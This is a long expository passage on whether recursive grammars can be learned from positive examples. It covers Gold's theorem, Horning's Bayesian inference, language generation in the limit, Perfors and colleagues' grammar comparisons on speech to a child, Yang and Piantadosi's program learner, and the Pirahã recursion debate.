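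Resnik (2026) thinks language models are useful tools but not cognitive models. He doubts that they are good models of the mind at any of the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what a system computes, the representations and procedures it uses, and its physical machinery. In a thought experiment of his that Futrell and Mahowald discuss, aliens learn to produce human language by reading everything people have ever written. Resnik asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in the aliens' heads to correspond to ours. Futrell and Mahowald expect more similarity than he does, and would want to study the aliens in any case. Resnik's question would apply equally if the aliens had a perfect recursive grammar.

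This suggests a way to sort the other complaints in the commentary by Bolhuis and colleagues. We can ask whether each one could also apply to a learner that certainly has recursive rules, such as a program that learns PCFGs.

Several of them could. Bolhuis and colleagues object that language models need enormous amounts of text and electricity, whereas the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that children go through stages of development that the models don't. A program that learns PCFGs might also need far too much text, or make none of the mistakes that children make. (On electricity, Futrell and Mahowald reply that many of the models linguists study are small, and estimate that training one costs about 36 cents.)

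Bolhuis and colleagues also cite two studies in which language models did not distinguish normal English from English written backwards, which they count as an impossible human language. But recursive rules don't distinguish the two either. If we reverse the right-hand side of every rule in a PCFG, the new grammar generates every sentence backwards, with the same probability as before. For example, S → aSb becomes S → bSa, which is equally recursive. A learner that treats English and reversed English alike may well differ from a child, but this doesn't show that it lacks recursion.

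The complaint that language models build no hierarchical structures does concern recursion, and it is a factual claim about particular networks. These networks could build such structures even though they learn from strings and produce probabilities.

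## What a learner can do without identifying the grammar

The two-rule grammar for aⁿbⁿ generates nesting of any depth, but somebody had to write its rules, and a child or a program starts with only sentences. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved that one version of the problem of learning a grammar from sentences has no solution. His theorem is about a learner that must settle permanently on a correct grammar, though many cognitive scientists have taken it as evidence that nobody could learn a language from examples alone. A learner can predict text well, or produce new grammatical sentences, without ever settling on a correct grammar.

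### Gold's theorem

Clark and Lappin (2013) state Gold's theorem precisely in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*. A learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from an unknown language and guesses a grammar after each one. The sequence includes every sentence of the language at least once, in any order and with any repetitions. Nobody tells the learner that a string is ungrammatical. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, on every such sequence, it eventually guesses a grammar that generates exactly the sentences of that language and never changes its guess. To identify a class of languages, it must do this for every language in the class. Gold proved that no learner can identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

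No learner can identify, from example sentences alone, every language in the class that consists of all finite languages and aⁿbⁿ. An adversary chooses the sentences and begins by repeating ab. The learner must eventually guess the language whose only sentence is ab, or it fails on that language. The adversary then adds aabb and alternates the two sentences until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two, then adds aaabbb, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the required guess, it has failed on a finite language. Otherwise, the adversary eventually shows every string in aⁿbⁿ, but the learner guesses a finite language infinitely many times and so never settles on aⁿbⁿ.

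This proof doesn't depend on nesting, because it also works with the language a, aa, aaa and so on, which a two-state machine can generate. Every finite language is also a finite-state language, so no learner can identify the class of finite-state languages. The same is true of the languages that n-gram models can define, if n isn't fixed in advance. An n-gram model with a large enough n can reproduce any finite list of sentences exactly, and a bigram model can generate a, aa, aaa and so on. If Gold's theorem showed that nobody could learn a recursive grammar from examples, it would show the same for n-gram models.

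The size of the class matters more than whether its grammars are recursive. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which classes a learner can identify, and *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) restates her result. Each language in the class needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its sentences that no smaller language inside it contains in full. In the class from the proof, aⁿbⁿ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a language in the class. In a finite class, every language has a tell-tale, which can be built by taking, for each smaller language inside it, one sentence that the smaller language lacks. If the vocabulary is fixed and the rules' length is limited, a learner can therefore identify any language that has a context-free grammar with at most fifty rules, including many languages with unlimited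 nesting.

Johnson (2004) describes the use of Gold's theorem to argue for innate knowledge of language. If children get no information about which strings are ungrammatical, something else must stop them from adopting a grammar that allows too much, and proponents conclude that this must be an innate ability specific to language. Clark and Lappin object that the theorem doesn't show what is built into a learner. They describe a learner that can guess any context-sensitive grammar, a more powerful kind than context-free grammars. It assumes that sentences arrive in order of length, so once it sees a sentence, it treats any shorter string it hasn't seen as ungrammatical. If a shorter sentence arrives later, it falls back on a grammar that lists only the sentences it has seen. Gold's standard requires a learner to succeed with every order of sentences, so by that standard this one can learn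 only finite languages. But its design doesn't restrict it to finite languages, and it learns far more when sentences do arrive in order of length.

### Sentences that arrive at random

Gold's adversary can withhold aaabbb for arbitrarily long, so the learner can't infer anything from its absence. Parents don't choose their sentences to exploit mistakes in a child's current grammar. Suppose instead that sentences come independently from the probabilistic grammar for aⁿbⁿ with p = 1/2. A quarter of them have more than two levels, so the chance of getting a thousand sentences in a row without one of these is (3/4)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁵. A learner that has seen a thousand sentences, all with at most two levels, can safely conclude that this grammar did not produce them.

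Missing sentences also count against a grammar that allows too much. The bigram model of the same strings gives aⁿbⁿ a probability of 4⁻ⁿ, while the recursive grammar gives it 2⁻ⁿ, so each sentence favours the recursive grammar by a factor of 2ⁿ. Ten sentences with 20 a's in total favour it by 2²⁰, or about a million. A grammar's posterior probability depends on both its prior probability and its fit to the data. Even if the learner initially considered the bigram model 1,000 times as probable, the recursive grammar would now be about 1,000 times as probable. The learner hasn't been told that aab is ungrammatical. The bigram model does worse because it gives two thirds of its probability to unbalanced strings, which never appear.

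Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969) turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure for PCFGs. The learner has a list of possible grammars, each with a prior probability, and receives sentences that one of them generates independently. It finds a grammar that can generate the sentences so far and multiplies that grammar's prior by the probability the grammar gives them. No grammar can give the sentences a probability above one, so any grammar whose prior is below this product must have a lower product. The learner checks the finitely many grammars that remain and guesses the one with the highest product.

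In one of Horning's examples, the data are ten strings of a's and b's with 32 letters in total. A grammar that allows every string takes 15 bits to write down, and encoding the data with it takes another 64. A grammar that allows only strings with an even number of a's takes 23 bits to write down, but encoding the data then takes about 51. Each additional bit halves a grammar's probability, so the narrower grammar is about 40 times as probable.

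Horning proved that, given enough sentences, the best grammar almost certainly becomes more probable, by as large a factor as one likes, than any grammar that assigns different probabilities to strings than it does. Misleading samples remain possible, but their total probability shrinks towards zero as the number of sentences grows. Poor priors only delay this result, provided that the correct grammar's prior isn't zero. Horning considered only unambiguous grammars. He also assumed that successive sentences are independent, which he called "the really strong condition" and which real conversation plainly violates. Still, the theorem shows that a statistical learner can find a recursive grammar without being corrected, and researchers have since used Bayesian comparisons of this kind on speech addressed to children.

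### Predicting without choosing a grammar

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff went further and dropped the list of grammars. Chater and Vitányi's *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* applies his work to children's learning. They assume that the text comes from some computer program with random coin tosses as its input. This assumption covers any PCFG whose probabilities a program can compute, and far stranger sources.

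Solomonoff's ideal learner considers every such program. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and programs that predict the text well gain weight. The learner's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. Solomonoff proved that the expected total of the learner's squared errors is finite, even over an endless text. If that total were 100, for example, the predicted probability of a symbol would be wrong by more than 0.1 at no more than 10,000 places on average, however long the text.

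This theorem does not require the learner to decide which program is right. Suppose one grammar of English allows unlimited centre-embedding and another stops at thirty levels. Ordinary text will never distinguish them, so the learner continues to give weight to both. The grammars make almost identical predictions about any text the learner is likely to see, so its uncertainty does almost no harm. If somebody then wrote a sentence with thirty-one levels, the learner could use the recursive grammar because it would still have some weight.

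Chater and Vitányi also proved that the ideal learner's judgements of grammaticality become arbitrarily good, in a probabilistic sense, if the text contains no errors. They add that no computer could carry out the ideal learner's calculations, and that the results apply to unlimited data and don't specify how fast learning happens. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, objects that their learner succeeds partly because it only has to handle text from computable random sources, and that even this restriction doesn't make learning feasible. Both points are correct, but text from such sources is much closer to what a child encounters than text chosen by Gold's adversary. Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data*, had already argued that if the supposed logical problem applied to language, it would apply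 to all learning from experience.

### Generating new sentences against an adversary

A learner that only has to produce sentences does not need randomly drawn examples either. Suppose the unknown language is either aⁿbⁿ or the larger language with any run of a's followed by any run of b's. If the adversary shows only balanced strings, the learner can never be certain which language it is, because an unbalanced string might still appear. But from the start, the learner can produce new balanced strings, which are grammatical in both languages.

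In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) extended this idea to infinite lists of possible languages. An adversary secretly chooses a language K from the list and shows its sentences one by one, in any order, eventually including them all. After each sentence, the algorithm must output a string. It can check whether a string belongs to any particular language on the list, but it isn't told which language is K or whether its outputs are correct. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, every output is a sentence of K that the adversary has not yet shown. All the languages on the list must be infinite, or the algorithm could run out of new sentences.

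Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The languages of context-free grammars are countable, because each grammar is a finite piece of text. The theorem therefore covers all infinite context-free languages, including the infinite finite-state languages.

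The algorithm looks for what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A language is critical if it contains all the sentences shown so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them. At step t, the algorithm considers the first t languages, takes the last critical one and outputs its first sentence that the adversary has not shown. Using the first language on the list that contains all the sentences shown so far would be simpler, but it fails if a language that contains all of K and more comes before K, because no sentence of K will ever rule out that language.

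For example, suppose that K is aⁿbⁿ and that the list begins with these languages:

1. any run of a's followed by any run of b's
2. aⁿbⁿ for odd n only
3. aⁿbⁿ for every n
4. aⁿbⁿ for every n except 5
5. aⁿbⁿ for n up to 5, and for multiples of 10

| Step | Sentence shown | Last critical language | Output | Is the output in K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ab | 1 | aab | no |
| 2 | aabb | 1 | aab | no |
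| 3 | aaabbb | 3 | a⁴b⁴ | yes |
| 4 | a⁴b⁴ | 4 | a⁶b⁶ | yes |
| 5 | a⁵b⁵ | 5 | a¹⁰b¹⁰ | yes |

The string aabb rules out language 2 at step 2, and a⁵b⁵ rules out language 4 at step 5. Language 1 always remains possible, and the algorithm never identifies K as language 3. But every output from step 3 onwards is valid, because the algorithm uses either K or a language inside K.

The general proof follows the same steps. If an earlier language on the list lacks some sentence of K, the adversary must eventually show that sentence, which rules the language out. Once all such languages are ruled out, every remaining earlier language contains K, so K is critical and stays critical. Any critical language later on the list must lie inside K, so once the algorithm looks far enough down the list to reach K, all its outputs are valid. For context-free grammars, no program can always determine whether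 one language lies inside another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem with a version that compares longer and longer initial parts of the languages, using only checks on individual strings.

### The price of staying safe

This definition of success is weaker than the one in Chomsky's argument. Chomsky required a grammar to generate all the sentences of English and nothing else. This theorem guarantees that the learner will generate only English sentences after a finite number of mistakes, but not that it will generate all of them. A program that printed "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on would eventually count as generating English, even though a finite-state grammar with one loop can produce this series and none of its sentences has any centre-embedding.

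Kleinberg and Mullainathan partly address this with a version in which the adversary also supplies the beginning of each output. Their theorem still holds if every language on the list has arbitrarily long continuations of that beginning. In the example above, the adversary could supply a hundred a's, and the algorithm would eventually have to complete such beginnings with at least a hundred levels of nesting.

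Covering the whole language is much harder. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) considered learners that receive random sentences and must eventually be able to produce every sentence they haven't seen, and no invalid strings. They proved that a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot do this for most collections of languages. The task is close to identification because a program that can produce exactly the sentences of a language is a grammar of that language.

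Horning's positive result also used random sentences, but his learner knew that the probabilities came from one of the grammars on its list. Kalavasis and colleagues allow any probabilities, as long as every sentence of the language can occur. A sentence may then be so rare that its absence from a large sample is no evidence that it is invalid. They also proved that, for any countable collection, a learner can combine full coverage with validity if it also gets examples of invalid strings. They suggest that the feedback language models receive after their initial training could therefore be crucial.

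An algorithm can generate a useful share of K without covering all of it. To measure that share, Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, list the sentences of K in a fixed order and track what fraction of the first N the algorithm ever outputs as N grows. The lower density is the largest fraction that coverage eventually stays above or arbitrarily close to. The 2024 algorithm can have a lower density of zero, because it may keep moving to narrower languages. Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm whose lower density is always at least 1/8. No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary can take half the sentences by always showing the earliest one that neither player has used. Later the same year, Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, proved that an algorithm can reach 1/2. The 1/2 limit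 would apply even if the algorithm knew K from the start, so it is due more to the rules of the game than to ignorance of the grammar.

The November paper also allows the adversary to permanently leave out infinitely many sentences. If the sentences it shows have lower density α in K, the algorithm can still cover at least α/2 of K. For example, an algorithm that saw only a third of the language could produce at least a sixth of it. This setting is closer to real text, which omits most possible sentences, although the adversary must still show infinitely many.

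These densities depend on how one lists the sentences, and they don't guarantee any particular share of nested ones. Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025), in *Representative Language Generation*, propose a requirement that could. They divide strings into groups and require the algorithm's output to match each group's share of the data so far. If the groups were sentences with no nesting, one level and more than one level, the algorithm could not meet this requirement by avoiding nested sentences. Peale and colleagues proved that the requirement can be met for any countable collection of languages and any finite set of non-overlapping groups. The basic version can be solved using only checks on whether individual strings belong to particular languages, but no single algorithm can meet the new requirement in general using only such checks, even if it can also check which group a string belongs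 to.

### Learning with little memory

The algorithms so far remember every sentence they have seen, which no person does. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that remembers nothing and responds only to the current sentence. It outputs a description of an infinite set of strings instead of a single string. For every countable collection of infinite languages, this learner can eventually produce only valid sets, provided the adversary repeats no sentence infinitely often. To choose a set, it goes down the list of languages, picks out those that contain the current sentence, and takes the strings they have in common. It goes as far down the list as it can while this set stays infinite.

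Its coverage is poor, though. With five possible languages, the best density it can guarantee is 1/6, and with eleven it is 1/252. Remembering a fixed number of the most recent sentences does not improve this, because the adversary can put long runs of uninformative sentences between the useful ones. Choosing which sentences to remember does help. With eleven languages, three well-chosen sentences raise the guarantee from 1/252 to 1/35, and nine are enough for full coverage. (These are limits on memory for training examples, not on a language model's context window.)

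*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) examines how many bits of memory a learner needs for finite-state languages recognisable by a machine with at most s states. A learner whose memory grows only as a polynomial in s and the size of the alphabet can eventually find a grammar that generates no invalid strings and misses no valid string longer than 2s − 2 symbols (28 symbols when s is 15). Exact identification requires memory that grows exponentially with s.

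### How many examples, and of what kind

None of these results shows that learning is fast enough to be useful. The 2024 algorithm considers one more language at each step, so its guarantee begins only when it reaches K. In my five-language example, K was third on the list. But if the list contains every grammar in order of length, a grammar that takes 1,000 bits to write down could have about 10³⁰¹ grammars before it.

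Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that any algorithm would need an infeasible number of examples for finite-state and context-free languages, and even for some much simpler classes of finite-state languages. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) credits them with proving that no computable function limits the number needed for context-free languages. These are worst cases over whole classes of languages, so they don't show that an algorithm would need as many for English.

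The learner in these theorems also gets different data from a child. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's adversary never makes a grammatical mistake, which makes learning easier than it would be from real speech, which is full of mistakes. But the learner gets only strings, which makes learning harder. As Clark and Lappin point out, a child also sees what people are talking about and can talk back.

The theorems do not describe how a neural network learns. The generation algorithm goes through a list of languages and checks each one against all the examples, while training a transformer adjusts its parameters in small steps to improve its predictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof shows that valid generation doesn't require identifying the language, but a trained network might still fail to generate valid sentences, or succeed only with the shallow nesting common in its training text.

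## Weighing recursive against non-recursive grammars on real speech

A recursive rule makes a grammar shorter, because one rule covers every level of nesting. But probabilities add up to one, so any probability the rule gives to sentences with ten levels leaves less for the short sentences people say. A list of the sentences heard so far wastes no probability on unheard sentences, but it grows with every new sentence and can't predict sentences that aren't on it. Which grammar a learner should prefer depends on how much length the recursive rule saves and how much probability it wastes, and both amounts depend on the data.

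Horning's procedure combined the two with Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of a grammar G, given data D, is proportional to its likelihood times its prior:

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G).

The prior P(G) is higher for shorter grammars, and the likelihood P(D | G) is the probability that the grammar would produce exactly the sentences observed. Horning's theorem applies once there are enough sentences, but a child, or a linguist with a few hours of recordings, has to compare the grammars long before that.

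### A worked example

Suppose a learner has heard ten strings: ab six times, aabb three times and aaabbb once. One candidate is the recursive grammar with the rules S → aSb and S → ab. The strings contain 15 a's, so producing them takes five uses of the recursive rule and ten of the other. The best-fitting probability for the recursive rule is therefore 5/15, or 1/3, and the likelihood is

(1/3)⁵ × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 7.1 × 10⁻⁵.

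The other candidate just lists the three strings, as S → ab, S → aabb and S → aaabbb, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its likelihood is

0.6⁶ × 0.3³ × 0.1 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴,

which is about 1.8 times as high. The recursive grammar fits worse partly because it reserves 1/27 of its probability for strings with more than three levels, and none of those occurred. It also has only one adjustable probability, which can't match the observed proportions exactly.

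The recursive grammar is much shorter, though, with five symbols on the right-hand sides of its rules compared with the list's twelve. Suppose each symbol takes two bits to encode, enough to pick one of four possibilities, and each bit halves the prior probability. The list's seven extra symbols then make it 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times less probable before the learner has heard anything. The list fits the data better by a factor of 1.8, which reduces the odds to about 9,300 to 1 in favour of the recursive grammar.

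The data haven't ruled out either grammar, but the learner can average their predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, as Solomonoff's ideal learner does. The string aaaabbbb is one level deeper than any in the data. The recursive grammar gives this string a probability of (1/3)³ × 2/3, or about 0.025. The list gives it zero, but has so little weight that the average is also about 0.025.

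The charge of two bits was arbitrary, so it is worth varying.

| Bits per symbol | Prior odds for recursion | Posterior odds for recursion | Probability of aaaabbbb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 11 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 128 to 1 | 73 to 1 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 16,384 to 1 | 9,300 to 1 | 0.025 |

Without a penalty for length, the list scores best because it fits the data best. The preference for recursion therefore comes from the prior, but any penalty above about 0.12 bits per symbol is enough to produce that preference here. The likelihood is needed too, because a grammar that allows every string of a's and b's can be even shorter than the recursive one, and only its poor fit counts against it.

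The result can also change with more evidence. If the learner kept hearing the three strings in the same proportions and never heard a fourth level, the list would catch up with the recursive grammar after about 170 strings, because its advantage in fit multiplies with every ten strings while the penalty for its extra length stays the same. By then, a learner using the recursive grammar would have expected to hear about six deeper strings.

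### Finite-state and context-free grammars on speech to a child

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, made this kind of comparison using what adults said to a boy called Adam, recorded when he was two to five. They replaced each word with its category, so "Eagles can fly" became noun, auxiliary, verb. They also removed ungrammatical sentences and the most complex kinds. That left 21,671 sentences but only 2,336 distinct sequences of categories, or sentence types. They counted each type once when calculating the likelihood.

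The candidates ranged from a list of every type to a one-state grammar in which any category can follow any other. Several finite-state and context-free grammars fell between these extremes. Each kind of grammar started with the same prior probability, and within a kind the prior fell with every extra category, rule and symbol. A computer search improved on hand-built versions of the finite-state and context-free grammars, and the table gives the scores of the best grammar of each kind.

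| Grammar | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all sentence types | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state grammar | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best finite-state grammar | −1,943 | −25,368 | −27,311 |
| Best context-free grammar | −1,111 | −25,889 | −27,000 |

These are natural logarithms, and less negative is better. The finite-state grammar fits the sentences better by 521, but the context-free grammar gains 832 from being simpler. It therefore leads by 311 overall, which puts the odds in its favor at e³¹¹, or about 10¹³⁵, to 1. It is simpler because a finite-state grammar often has to repeat its rules for a prepositional phrase after a subject, after an object and after a verb.

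These odds compare only the grammars that somebody tried, so they are less conclusive than they sound. Perfors and colleagues built the context-free grammars by hand, using linguists' usual categories, and made the first finite-state ones by converting a context-free grammar. A critic could suspect that this handicapped the finite-state side. Perfors and colleagues answer that a better context-free grammar would only strengthen their result, so the risk is that they missed a better finite-state one. To look for one, they ran a program that built finite-state grammars from scratch. Its best total was −28,414, much worse than the converted grammar's.

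That is somewhat reassuring, but it also shows that the automatic search hadn't found the best finite-state grammar. The local search had improved the top-scoring finite-state grammar by 1,202 over its hand-built version, about four times the gap that remained between it and the top-scoring context-free grammar. Another improvement of that size would reverse the result. Context-free grammars also don't always score better, since the smaller of the two that Perfors and colleagues tried lost to two of the finite-state grammars.

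Counting each sentence type only once matters even more. When Perfors and colleagues counted all 21,671 sentences separately, the best finite-state grammar beat the best context-free grammar by about 10,000. Repetition gives more weight to a close fit but not to a short grammar, which is also why the list overtook the recursive grammar in the worked example.

Their solution was a model in which speakers sometimes build a sentence from the grammar and sometimes repeat a stored one, such as "How's it going?" The learner must estimate how many repetitions are new uses of the grammar. Under this model, the context-free grammar scored better again, by 299. The model is a sensible account of why people say the same things so often. However, the computer could search only part of the enormous number of ways to divide the sentences between the grammar and memory. The preference for phrase structure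 thus depends on an assumption about memory as well as on the grammars.

Other changes made less difference. The context-free grammar stayed ahead when the corpus included 191 ungrammatical sentence types and the grammars had the extra rules needed to cover them. It was also ahead on a single hour of conversation from when Adam was two years and three months old. People had already sorted the words into categories for this learner, so a real child couldn't draw the conclusion that quickly.

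The preferred grammars also handled a construction that never appeared in the recordings. The adults had said "Eagles that are alive can fly", but nobody had asked a question like "Can eagles that are alive fly?" Both context-free grammars accepted the question, and the three main finite-state grammars did not. The context-free grammars could build it by combining rules they already used for simple questions and relative clauses. They rejected "Are eagles that alive can fly?", which someone might produce by moving the first auxiliary to the front.

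### What Berwick and Chomsky say is missing

This example comes from Chomsky's argument that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because they form such questions correctly with little or no evidence. Berwick and colleagues (2011), among them Chomsky, reply that the puzzle was why children's rules refer to structure, and that Perfors and colleagues answered a different question. A learner could discover that sentences consist of nested phrases and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary.

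Berwick and colleagues also want an explanation of what sentences can't mean. "Is the boy who lost left?" can ask whether the boy who lost is left, but not whether the boy who is lost left. A grammar that just accepts the string doesn't explain why. They suggest a fairer test, which would add question-forming rules to both the finite-state and the context-free grammars. Some of these rules would depend on structure and others only on word order, so the learner would choose among four kinds of grammar. Nobody yet knows which it would choose.

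This is a good objection to any claim to have explained how children learn to form questions. Perfors and colleagues deliberately left out rules that relate questions to statements, so their learner can't match a question to its corresponding statement. But Chomsky's proof about Markov models concerns which strings a device can generate, and the two groups agree about that. Using a few thousand sentence types, Perfors and colleagues weighed grammars by probability and reached Chomsky's 1956 conclusion that finite-state grammars are inadequate. Berwick and colleagues call the result "welcome confirmation" of that conclusion.

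### A grammar with both kinds of rule

A context-free grammar can limit embedding to a fixed depth, so a preference for phrase structure doesn't imply a preference for unlimited recursion. In *How recursive is language?*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues therefore compared context-free grammars that differed mainly in their rules for noun phrases, using the same 2,336 sentence types.

The first grammar had recursive rules such as NP → NP PP, which adds a prepositional phrase (PP) to any noun phrase (NP), including one that already has a prepositional phrase. The second replaced these with separate rules for each level of nesting and allowed at most two nested relative clauses, though it kept a recursive rule for strings of adjectives. The third had the recursive rules and non-recursive copies of them that applied only to simple noun phrases like "the dog".

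| Noun-phrase rules | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive only | −1,085 | −26,375 | −27,460 |
| Limited depth | −1,471 | −25,813 | −27,284 |
| Both | −1,394 | −25,827 | −27,221 |

The purely recursive grammar was the simplest by a wide margin, as Chomsky's argument from simplicity would predict, but it came last because it gave so much probability to sentences absent from the data. The mixed grammar beat the depth-limited one by 63 natural-log units, or odds of about 2 × 10²⁷ to 1. Its non-recursive copies of the recursive rules generate most of the ordinary noun phrases, so the recursive rules can have low probabilities. It therefore fits the data almost as well as the depth-limited grammar but allows nesting of any depth.

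In a second comparison, Perfors and colleagues gave subjects and objects separate noun-phrase rules. Each could have recursive rules, non-recursive rules or both, which made nine grammars, all of which did better than the original three. The best grammar had both kinds of rule for subjects but only recursive rules for objects. Adults talking to Adam often used complex objects, as in "Butch is a little boy who plays with Bozo the clown", while most subjects were pronouns or names.

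This difference matters for Chomsky's proof, because recursion in objects usually branches to the right, while relative clauses inside subjects produce centre-embedding. The evidence for unlimited recursion in subjects is fragile, because it assumes that the many noun phrases recorded without a verb are subjects. When Perfors and colleagues treated them as objects, the best grammars limited the depth of recursion in subjects. No subject in the data then had two or more levels of recursion, so a recursive rule did not simplify the grammar and assigned probability to deeper subjects that never occurred.

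The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that a statistical learner can find good reason in ordinary speech to adopt a recursive rule, even when deep nesting is rare. But the sentences addressed to one child don't settle whether it should adopt one for centre-embedding. The corpus also leaves out 1,636 sentences in which one clause is the object of another, because they would have made the calculation harder, so a fuller test would include more recursion.

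### Learning programs instead of choosing grammars

In both studies, people wrote the recursive grammars, and the learner only had to choose among the candidates it was given. Critics object that the hypothesis space already contained the answer. Perfors and colleagues accept that a learner must be able to represent recursion before it can adopt a recursive grammar, but deny that it must know in advance that language is recursive. With only eight sentence types, the same procedure preferred a memorised list to any context-free grammar, so being able to represent phrase structure didn't force the learner to choose it.

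Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, answered the objection more thoroughly by removing the list of candidates. Their learner builds short programs from basic operations, such as joining strings, taking the first character, testing a condition and flipping a coin. A program can call itself. The possible programs cover every computation, and shorter ones have higher priors. For aⁿbⁿ, the learner was not given a context-free grammar, but it found a program that writes an a and a b and flips a coin to decide whether to run itself again between them.

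Yang and Piantadosi tested this learner on 74 artificial languages, giving it only examples of correct strings. It often needed fewer than ten. It learned finite-state languages, context-free ones such as aⁿbⁿ and the mirror-image language, and some that no context-free grammar can generate, including the copy language. It scored nearly perfectly on aⁿbⁿcⁿ after about ten strings, whereas a learner that only memorised strings would need about 100,000 to do as well. The test closest to English used categories instead of words and included clauses inside clauses, as in "The delightful accordionist by the old cafe knew that music heals". After a few hundred strings, the learner had a program that closely approximated the grammar.

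The learner had difficulty with strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, and it never learned the language in which each string repeats as many times as it has letters. It learned runs of a's whose length is a power of two only approximately, even with large amounts of data. It also failed to learn a finite-state model of English auxiliaries, as in "Judy may have been being given bread". Its success depends more on the length of a language's description than on the kind of machine the language requires. The auxiliary language has no short program, although it needs only a few states, whereas aⁿbⁿcⁿ has a very short program but needs unlimited memory.

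A large hypothesis space can need less built-in information than a small one, so building in every possible computation can be a smaller assumption than building in one grammar. Yang and Piantadosi illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that holds every possible book. The phrase "all possible books" describes the whole library, while describing a single book usually takes much longer.

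This answers the objection about the amount of built-in knowledge, but the choice of basic operations still affects which languages have short programs. One operation inserts a string into the middle of another, which makes long-distance dependencies easy to express. It isn't essential for nesting, though, since the earlier version described by Yang (2017), in a draft with the same title, learned aⁿbⁿ and the Dyck language without it.

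A short description of the hypothesis space doesn't make the right hypothesis easy to find, either. Search runs took between a minute and seven days. In *Another model not for the learning of language*, Kodner, Caplan and Charles Yang (not Yuan Yang, Piantadosi's co-author) object that such a search is impractical and tells us little about how children learn. They point out that a week of computing wasn't enough to learn the language of English auxiliaries, which has only 35 sentences.

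Kodner and colleagues' other main complaint is that Yang and Piantadosi compared only the 25 most probable strings from each program with the 25 most common in the data, or 100 for the English-like grammar. A program could score well this way and still get rare sentences wrong. Kodner and colleagues showed that a trigram model, which nobody considers an adequate model of English, scored well on several of the languages.

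Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Kodner et al.*, note that those languages were all finite-state, so an n-gram model's success on them is no surprise. Measured by the same score, n-gram models failed on languages that aren't finite-state. The reply is convincing for aⁿbⁿ, which has one string at each depth. Its 25 most common strings normally go 25 levels deep, so a learner that has seen ten strings must generalize beyond them to get a high score. The reply is less convincing for the English-like grammar, which has a great many strings. After 200 examples, programs with similar posterior probabilities still disagreed about strings the learner hadn't seen.

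Kodner and colleagues see this disagreement as a serious difference from children, who end up with very similar grammars. Piantadosi and Yang claim only to have described the problem that children solve, not the method they use. The search time therefore doesn't refute their claim, but a few days of computing on tidy strings of symbols also can't show that a child could learn English this way.

Real speech can obscure a language's basic rules. In "Which dog is she chasing?", both noun phrases come before the main verb, which could mislead an infant learning that English puts objects after verbs. Perkins and Hunter built a Bayesian learner for this problem in *Modeling Regularization in Language Acquisition as Noise-Tolerant Grammar Selection*. The learner assumes that a small set of strict core rules produced some of the data and that unknown "noise" rules produced the rest. It learned basic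 word order and case marking from realistic data, while a learner with only a general preference for consistent rules did not.

Perkins and Hunter conclude that some successful learning depends on a restricted set of grammatical options, contrary to the approach of Perfors and colleagues and of Yang and Piantadosi. Their result shows that a Bayesian learner doesn't have to start as a blank slate. Its prior and hypothesis space can include as much knowledge of grammar as the evidence about children requires. Perkins and Hunter didn't test recursion, however, so their result doesn't show that a learner needs special help with nesting.

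### Pirahã

The method could also help in the dispute over whether every human language has recursion. In 2005, the linguist Daniel Everett argued that Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has none in its phrase structure. Other linguists, including Andrew Nevins, David Pesetsky and Cilene Rodrigues, disputed this. In *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã* (2016), Futrell, Stearns and colleagues searched a collection of natural Pirahã speech for centre-embedding, clauses that act as objects, embedded possessors and several other constructions. They found no unambiguous evidence of sentences embedded recursively in other sentences.

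A construction's absence from a corpus doesn't by itself show that the grammar forbids it. Perfors and colleagues propose scoring at least one recursive and one non-recursive grammar of Pirahã on a representative corpus. The recursive grammar would score worse if assigning probability to sentences absent from the corpus hurt its score more than its shorter length helped. The test would use the whole corpus rather than a few doubtful sentences, but linguists would still have to agree on how to analyse those sentences before anyone could write the grammars.

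The worked example suggests that such a comparison might be close. Suppose the ten strings had been ab seven times and aabb three times. The list would then have six symbols against the recursive grammar's five, so at two bits per symbol the prior odds would favor recursion by only 4 to 1. The list fits the strings about 2.5 times better, which reduces those odds to 1.6 to 1. Another ten strings in the same proportions would shift the odds in favor of the list. When a language has at most one level of embedding, a recursive rule makes the grammar only slightly shorter, and a modest change to the prior could decide the result.

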